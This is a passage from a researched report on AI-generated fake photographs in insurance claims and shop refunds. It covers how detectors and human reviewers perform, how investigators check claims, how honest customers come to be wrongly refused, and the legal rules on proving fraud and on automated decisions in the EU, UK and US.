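Reviewers can also keep trusting a detector after it becomes less accurate. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025) reports a deepfake experiment in which people's willingness to accept the AI's advice depended on how capable they expected it to be. If a new image model halves a detector's recall, reviewers who remember its earlier successes may still trust it when it passes an image as genuine.

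Keeping the reviewer independent is difficult in a claims department, because the reviewer knows that the software flagged every claim it referred. Mixing in a random share of other claims, as the previous section proposed for deterrence, would help because the reviewer could no longer assume that every referred claim had been flagged.

### Speed targets

The time companies allow for each file affects which job a reviewer can do. VentaVid's *AI-Generated Insurance Fraud* (2026), a review of published evidence by a company that sells services to insurers, estimates that an appraiser completes three or four inspections a day in the field and 15 to 20 from photographs. By 2017 the American insurer Allstate was assessing about half of drivable cars from customers' photographs. Its handling time fell from 5–7 days to 24 hours, and it replaced more than 500 field adjuster roles.

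A reviewer who handles 16 files in an eight-hour day has half an hour for each. Calling the customer, waiting for a video and phoning the garage might take two hours on one doubtful claim, the time allowed for four files. The investigation may benefit the insurer, but it makes the reviewer look less productive if their manager counts closed files.

Refund staff work under similar pressure. One platform worker in the interview study would lose a performance bonus for missing a response-rate target, and a merchant described having to reply within minutes or lose points on the shop's rating. Another worker needed a supervisor's agreement before rejecting a customer's evidence. That rule protects honest customers from hasty refusals, but if refusing takes much more time than approving, a busy reviewer will tend to approve. A company can reduce the pressure by leaving referred claims out of its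 speed targets and counting investigation time as useful work.

### Finding out what happened

Investigators rely mainly on questions whose answers can be checked. If a driver reports scraping a door against a post, the investigator can ask where the post is and request a photograph of it. A real collision may have left paint on the post at the same height as the dent, and the driver should be able to say which way the car was moving. A forger has to invent answers that agree with each other and with the place. Honest people can also misremember, so one wrong detail is a reason to ask again, not proof of fraud.

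Trade knowledge helps an investigator notice damage that could not have happened as the customer describes. A clothing seller told Zhang and colleagues that a zip could not have fallen off a new garment because the maker had sewn it completely into the fabric. Another merchant doubted a picture of a plastic phone case snapped neatly across the middle. The head of Boll & Branch applied similar knowledge of torn cotton. These judgments rely on knowledge of the product, so they should remain useful when image models improve. They can still be wrong, because factories sometimes make faulty goods, and nobody established whether the zip claim was false.

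People can spot other forgeries using everyday knowledge. Van der Laan describes a photograph of a broken car mirror in which the reflection showed the mirror still intact. VentaVid reports that a Norwegian insurer caught a generated picture of a pair of glasses with three arms. In the experiment on claims photographs, one participant rejected a picture of burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes, because nobody would serve them together. All four AI models accepted it with high confidence.

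The strongest evidence comes from outside the claimant's control. The Institutes, an American insurance education body, describes a claim with a photo of a van that appeared to have a cracked bumper. Investigators found the unedited original online, which settled the question more firmly than suspicion about the photo's appearance could. Inspecting the car in person is better still. VentaVid points out that an adjuster standing beside a car automatically confirms that the damage exists on that vehicle, in that place and at that time, none of which a photograph establishes by itself.

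An investigator also takes responsibility for the result. Berger and colleagues note that the law can hold a human expert accountable for a decision, but not an algorithm. A named person who refuses a claim can explain the reasons, hear an objection and correct a mistake. This is a reason to have a person answer for each refusal, but that person need not gather the evidence. The next section covers the legal rights customers have to such a person.

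### Whether software could do the investigating

An AI agent can now do some of an investigator's work, such as asking for a photograph of the post, comparing the invoice with the pictures, looking up the weather and searching earlier claims. Allianz's food-spoilage system already runs several such checks in minutes. An agent can also question every customer, including those whose claims are too small to justify a reviewer's wages, and it has no quota of files to close.

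*The Follow-Up Effect* and *Multimodal-SEA*, described earlier, provide the evidence against leaving the decision to agents. In these studies, several models approved claims on the customer's word alone, and forged pictures made agents easier to deceive. These are failures of particular models, so neither result should be treated as a permanent limit. GPT-6.1-Sol resisted the customers' false statements, and a model instructed to consider whether anyone would plate burnt toast with fresh tomatoes might well reject the picture.

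People also fail at this work, as the fire officials in Zunyi did. A reviewer who sees only what the claimant sends has the same problem as an agent, so the source of the evidence may matter more than whether a person or a program examines it. Wu and colleagues recommend that anyone making an important decision obtain authenticated source records and confirm the facts through an independent channel. Software can do this when the records are online. When the only independent evidence is the car itself, someone has to inspect it, although an agent can book the visit.

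An insurer could test how much human investigators add by having them and AI agents handle the same claims, with the same power to ask questions, search records and order an inspection. It would collect several hundred claims for which a repairer had established the truth, recruit actors to play the claimants, and give half of them forged pictures and a prepared story. It would then compare the false claims each group paid, the honest claims each refused and the cost of each decision. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

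## Genuine claims wrongly refused and the right to a human decision

Software and human reviewers both reject some genuine photographs. An insurer that refuses a claim as fraudulent may also cancel the policy and enter the customer in a fraud register that other companies consult.

Sarah Durkin, director of investigation at Woodgate & Clark, warned in September 2026 about people dismissing genuine claim footage as AI, O'Hanlon reported. Verisk's survey of American claims professionals found a similar problem with detection tools. According to Claims Journal's *Study Shows Consumer Willingness to Edit Claim Images*, 65% said their companies used outside AI detection tools, and 35% reported false positives.

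Nobody has counted the honest customers whose claims failed as a result. No published ombudsman decision appears to depend on an AI-image detector's score, perhaps because disputes take months or years to reach that stage and customers may never learn that their insurer used a detector. The closest evidence comes from disputes over other weak signs of forgery.

### How an honest customer comes under suspicion

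Ordinary handling of a file can resemble tampering. Appraisal Engine's *Why Insurance Claim Photo Evidence Is Under New Scrutiny in 2026*, a company blog post, lists several examples. Heavy phone processing and "enhance" filters can trigger a test for generated images. A repair shop's photograph will not match the customer's phone, and a picture the customer resends when a claim reopens looks like a duplicate. The post gives no error rates, but its explanations are consistent with the tests described earlier, in which compression and resizing shifted detectors' scores for genuine photographs.

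A British couple claimed for a stolen laptop, but the metadata of two photographs of it showed dates after the claim, so the insurer, UKI, concluded that they still had the laptop. The husband said he had taken the pictures months earlier for a repair, and that his phone showed the earlier date. The couple learned of the fraud marker against them only when a lender turned down their mortgage application.

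In 2022, the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free British body that settles disputes between customers and financial companies, ruled on a complaint against the insurer UKI. In that decision, *DRN-3332271*, the ombudsman called the metadata of two photographs "a very narrow basis" for finding fraud. A simple internet search had turned up people whose photographs changed date when downloaded from the cloud, though the ombudsman didn't decide whether that had happened here. The dates justified further investigation, but UKI had to remove the fraud marker and pay £300.

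Honest editing is another cause of wrongful refusals. Customers brighten dark pictures, crop out the rest of the room or sharpen a blurred number plate. About half of the consumers Verisk surveyed saw nothing wrong with brightening a picture. In the same survey, 53% of insurers believed that at least half of the policyholders who alter claim media don't realise the edit may count as fraud.

AI writing tools add a similar risk. Hughes (2026), in *How ChatGPT is turning honest claimants into insurance fraudsters*, argues that insurers and technology providers have a responsibility to act as more customers use these tools to handle their claims. Suppose a customer tells a chatbot that she found a leak in the morning, and the chatbot writes in her letter that the pipe burst overnight. If she later tells an investigator that she doesn't know when it burst, her answer will differ from the letter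 even though she hasn't lied.

The Financial Ombudsman Service's 2026 decision *DRN-5955441* concerns a customer, Miss H, who claimed for water damage to her flat. A builder's quotations displayed badly, so she copied them into a Word file without changing the work or the prices. Her insurer, Protector, paid for the floor but refused the rest of the claim as fraud. She had sent screenshots of her messages with the builder and the builder's contact details, and nothing suggested that Protector had tried to contact the builder. The ombudsman accepted that the odd format justified questions, but Miss H had answered them, so Protector had to reconsider the claim, remove any fraud marker and pay her £500.

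Some honest claims look suspicious because the event was unlikely. An Australian driver said the car behind hit his 1985 Holden, insured for A$85,000, when he braked for a kangaroo. Insurance News' *AFCA rejects 'inexact proof' of fraud in crash dispute* reports that his insurer, AAI, relied on a consultant working for the other driver's insurer. The Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA) found no evidence that the drivers knew each other. It required AAI to settle the claim, delete its references to fraud and pay A$2,000 in compensation.

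### What an accusation costs

*Our 16-month battle to prove we're not insurance fraudsters*, from the British consumer organisation Which?, describes how the Moss family cleared themselves after spilling nail polish on a bedroom carpet in 2020. Francis Moss's wife first said she had dropped the bottle and later that she had knocked it off a table. The insurer, RSA, thought photographs of the stain showed that someone had poured the polish, and a forensic expert who looked at the pictures agreed that this was more likely. Nobody visited the house. RSA refused the claim, cancelled the policy, put Mrs Moss on a fraud database and billed the couple £570 for a report that it would not let them read.

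An ombudsman at first sided with RSA, because its report was the only expert evidence. The couple then paid £480 for their own expert, who studied videos of them recreating the spill. He pointed out that a bottle spinning as it fell could have made the same pattern. RSA didn't contest this, and the ombudsman ordered it to pay the claim, the family's costs and compensation.

While the dispute lasted, the family paid more for insurance. The price-comparison site Confused.com told Which? that customers who declare a refused or cancelled policy pay 80% to 90% more on average. Customers can stop declaring most claims after five years, but insurers can ask about a cancelled policy indefinitely.

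Suspicion is more common than a formal accusation. In a 2021 Which? survey, 6% of 1,989 people who had made car claims and 10% of 1,509 who had made home claims felt their insurer had doubted the claim to some degree. The survey couldn't show how many of these doubted claimants were honest.

Forged pictures can also be used against customers. *Airbnb Traveller Hit With A$1,700 Damage Claim* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that a guest challenged a host's demand supported by a disputed photograph of a toilet, and that Airbnb eventually rejected the demand. An automatic decision to charge a guest therefore needs the same chance of appeal as a refusal to pay.

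### When suspicion falls on a whole area

After the durian fraud, platforms placed restrictions on all of Hengshan county without needing evidence against any individual. Suppose a county has 200,000 online shoppers and 20 of them forge refund photographs. Blocking the county stops the 20 forgers but also shuts out the other 199,980 shoppers, who can't clear themselves by sending better evidence because nobody has examined their claims.

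A forger can also use an address in another county. Platforms could instead apply extra checks to individual orders, for example by asking for a live video when several new accounts share a delivery address.

Blocking an area may also break discrimination law where place is closely tied to ethnicity. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a Bulgarian electricity company that had hung its meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district because of tampering there, but put them within easy reach elsewhere. The court held that treating a whole district as suspect could amount to ethnic discrimination, even against a shopkeeper there who was not Roma, and left the final ruling to the Bulgarian court. A refund platform that blocked such a district would face the same argument.

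### What an insurer has to prove

In England, an insurer that alleges fraud has to show that the fraud is more likely than not. The courts consider it inherently unlikely that someone would deliberately damage their own property, so the evidence has to be strong enough to overcome that. A flag from the detector in the 10,000-claim example would not even show that fraud was more likely than not, because only 44% of the claims it flagged were false.

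The High Court's *Malhotra Leisure Limited v Aviva Insurance Limited* (2025) shows how demanding the test can be. During the 2020 lockdown, water escaped from a tank in the loft of a Newcastle hotel and ran down through three storeys. Aviva argued that the owner had caused the flood on purpose. Only the owner had access to the loft, and the flood could have been an accident only if a valve had failed while two pipes were blocked. However, the experts agreed that silt settles more readily in a little-used system.

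The judge found that an accident remained plausible and that no evidence supported any of the ways Aviva suggested someone had caused the flood. The law firm HSF Kramer explains that evidence of fraud must be cogent enough to eliminate any other plausible explanation. The owner won nearly five years after the flood.

Ombudsmen apply similar standards. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5957962* (2025), the ombudsman asked for "clear strong proof" and said a list of concerns and discrepancies would rarely be enough. The insurer, Tesco, won because an engineer had inspected both cars and concluded that the damage didn't fit the described collision. In *DRN-6053870* (2026), the ombudsman told the insurer to carry on assessing the claim because its evidence was mostly circumstantial and the other driver's insurer had already paid in full.

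Independent records can be enough to refuse a claim without an inspection. A cyclist sent his insurer, Zurich, photographs with metadata and GPS data from his ride. But Zurich's records showed that he had doubled the insured value of a bicycle on the day of the accident and added accidental-damage cover the next day, two minutes after asking how to claim. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5824761* upheld the refusal in 2026, after Zurich had given him a chance to explain.

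A detector score is weak proof of fraud partly because it indicates only whether an image was altered. The insurer also has to show that the alteration made the damage look worse, and that the customer knew about it and meant to gain. Suppose an insurer is 90% sure that someone altered a picture, 70% sure that any alteration made the damage look worse, and 90% sure that in such a case the customer acted dishonestly. The chance that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 57%. If a garage finds that a bumper shown as damaged is intact, that directly settles whether the picture exaggerated the damage and makes dishonesty much easier to prove.

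An insurer that doubts a claim can ask for more proof and leave the claim open instead of alleging fraud, because the customer normally has to show that a loss occurred. But insurers can abuse alternatives to alleging fraud. Over a decade ago the British ombudsman criticised insurers that suspected fraud, couldn't prove it and refused claims on other grounds, according to Insurance News' *British insurers 'must prove' fraud suspicions*.

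Shops rarely need to prove fraud. In the EU and the UK, a buyer has to show that the goods are faulty, and for a period after delivery the law generally presumes that the fault was there from the start. A shop that doubts a photograph of a broken mug can ask for the mug itself. Keeping the goods until the refund arrives therefore helps an honest buyer, though it helps little with perishable goods such as fruit.

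### A real loss with a false picture

A driver might have a cracked bumper repaired, realise she has no photograph of the damage, and ask an image model to recreate it. The law treats a false picture of a real loss differently from an invented claim.

The leading English case is the UK Supreme Court's *Versloot Dredging BV v HDI Gerling Industrie Versicherung AG* (2016). A ship's owners claimed about €3.2 million after a flood ruined the main engine. To speed up payment, they lied about what the crew had told them regarding an alarm. The insurers owed the money whether or not the story was true, and the court decided by four to one that the owners did not forfeit the claim by lying. The older forfeiture rule still applies to invented and dishonestly exaggerated claims, so a driver who enlarges a real dent to get more money can lose the whole payment.

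Many policies go further and let the insurer refuse any claim that relies on false evidence. The judge in the hotel case thought that such a clause should apply only if the lie relates directly to the claim, is meant to improve the customer's chances, and could improve them significantly. His view on this point does not bind other courts. The recreated bumper picture would probably meet all three conditions, so the driver would be much safer sending the repair invoice and explaining that she had no photograph. A brightened photograph of a real crack probably would not meet them.

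Many American property policies are void if the customer intentionally misrepresents a material fact. But Debevoise notes that when the proof of fraud isn't definitive, insurers often pay the undisputed part of a claim and deny only the inflated part. If they refuse the whole claim and turn out to be wrong, the customer may sue them for bad faith.

### Automated refusals under EU law

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Where the exception is contract or consent, the company must still let the person reach a human, put their case and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to health data, such as a photograph of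 an injury.

Refusing to pay for a wrecked car would normally count as significant, and closing a seller's account might too. Refusing a €10 refund is harder to classify, because the sum is small but the buyer may have a legal right to it.

A company can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "refuse". The EU's data protection authorities say that human involvement is meaningful only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this to Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. The court found no proof that Uber's staff had done much more than rubber-stamp the software's conclusions.

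An insurer can use the earlier arithmetic to test its own reviewers. In that example, 154 of the 274 flagged claims were honest. If reviewers refused 95% of the flagged claims, they would be refusing at least 140 honest ones, which would be strong evidence that they were only confirming the flag.

The company that supplies a score can also be responsible for the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it to accept or reject a customer. That score predicted whether a person would repay a loan, so a court would have to extend the reasoning to cover a detector's score for a photograph.

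The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups that opposes the change, describes it as a move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise draft by member states dropped the proposal, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The wider package was still before the Council and Parliament in July 2026 (EDRi, *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not*, 2026), and the existing text applies until they adopt a new one.

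The EU AI Act adds little for these claims. It places heavy duties on a list of "high-risk" systems, which includes software for assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. The list doesn't include car or home insurance claims or shop refunds, and its entry on credit scoring expressly excludes software that detects financial fraud. The Act's right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, so someone whose car claim is refused has to rely on the GDPR. Employers may face more duties, because the list includes tools that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, which could cover a detector used to discipline staff over expense receipts.

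Amendments to the Act came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that the Council and Parliament had both entered negotiations with positions on extending the deadlines for high-risk systems.

### The revised rules in the UK

On 5 February 2026, the UK replaced its version of Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which don't apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox describes this in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. A British insurer may now let software refuse a car claim even if the decision fits none of the three exceptions, but the old restrictions largely remain for health data and other sensitive information.

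A company that makes significant decisions by software alone must tell customers about the decision, let them respond, give them access to a person and let them contest the result. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains the restrictions and safeguards in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Inside Privacy quotes the ICO's description of the new system as "a right of challenge with safeguards".

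A decision falls outside these rules only if a person was meaningfully involved in making it. Chambers and Partners, in advice for employers, explains that the person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. Reviewing a refusal only after the customer complains can satisfy the safeguard but doesn't make the original decision a human one. The ICO (2026), in an assessment of its guidance, cites evidence that human involvement is inconsistent across companies. Since 19 June 2026 companies have also had to follow statutory rules for handling data protection complaints, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*.

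### Health claims and property claims in the United States

Most American laws that require a person to make the decision to deny a claim concern health insurance. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or other qualified health professional to make any decision that denies care as medically unnecessary. Arizona's law requiring a medical director to review such denials took effect in July 2026. Florida legislators introduced a bill for the 2026 session that would extend human review to denials in other kinds of insurance.

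People with car or home insurance rely on older state laws against unfair claims handling. These generally require insurers to investigate reasonably before refusing a claim and to explain the refusal accurately, whether a person or a program made the decision. The national association of state insurance regulators applied the same principle to AI in a 2023 model bulletin, which many states have adopted. Under the bulletin, insurers should govern and test their AI systems, but a person doesn't have to review every denial. These rules don't cover shop refunds, which depend on the shop's policy, warranty law and disputes through the buyer's card company.

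| Rule | Car and home claims | Shop refunds | Health insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Yes, for significant decisions | Uncertain for small sums | Yes, with stricter limits |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Yes, for significant decisions | Uncertain for small sums | Yes, with stricter limits |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | No | No | Risk assessment and pricing only |
| US state laws requiring human review | Rarely | No | In several states |
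| US state laws on unfair claims handling | Yes | No | Often |

### What a fair refusal contains

UKI, the insurer in the laptop case, later handled a fire claim far more carefully. In March 2025 it sent the customer a letter listing its concerns, including high electricity use in a house that was supposed to be empty. She explained the electricity use but could not resolve most of the other concerns, and she had not told UKI that her partner's company owned one of the homes it was renting for her. In June UKI refused the claim and gave its remaining reasons in writing. In 2026 the Financial Ombudsman Service found that she had received a fair right of reply and upheld the refusal (*DRN-6017072*).

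The same steps would work for a disputed photograph. A letter about the bumper could explain that the customer's close-up of 3 March shows a crack, while a garage's picture of 5 March shows the bumper intact. It could also say that a detector flagged the close-up, and give the customer two weeks to send the original file, show the car on a video call or bring it in. A named reviewer who had not worked on the claim, and who had the power to pay it, would then decide. The insurer should keep the file exactly as it arrived, because its own copies may have lost the traces that could clear the customer. Carpe's *How to Detect AI-Generated Photos in Insurance Claims* (2026), a post by a company in this market, also recommends preserving the original evidence.

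The letter should also explain how to appeal. Which? advises customers to keep a dated record of events, ask for written reasons and request the data the company holds about them. In Britain they can then go to the ombudsman for free. Anyone considering paying for an expert should first ask the ombudsman what kind of evidence would count.

Insurers object that giving detailed reasons for a refusal helps forgers improve their fakes. A forger who learns that the lettering on a poster exposed a fake will check the lettering next time, and one who learns the detector's threshold can adjust an image until its score falls just below that threshold. Secrecy can also protect an ongoing investigation. California's claims regulations require insurers to give the factual and legal grounds for a denial, but don't require them to reveal anything that would alert a customer to a fraud investigation.

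The objection that disclosure helps forgers is strongest for the detector's settings and much weaker for the evidence about a particular claim. Telling a customer that the garage photographed an intact bumper does not show a forger how to evade the detector. An insurer can disclose that it used a detector, and what the detector flagged, without publishing its threshold.

Independent bodies can examine material that is too sensitive to hand over. In a 2025 case about an Austrian credit assessment, the EU's Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an explanation of how an automated decision used their data. A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. In the Tesco case, the British ombudsman similarly read the engineer's report without passing it to the customer. This protects the insurer's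 methods, but it prevents customers from pointing out mistakes the way the Moss family eventually did. After the family's case, RSA said it was reconsidering its policy of withholding such reports.
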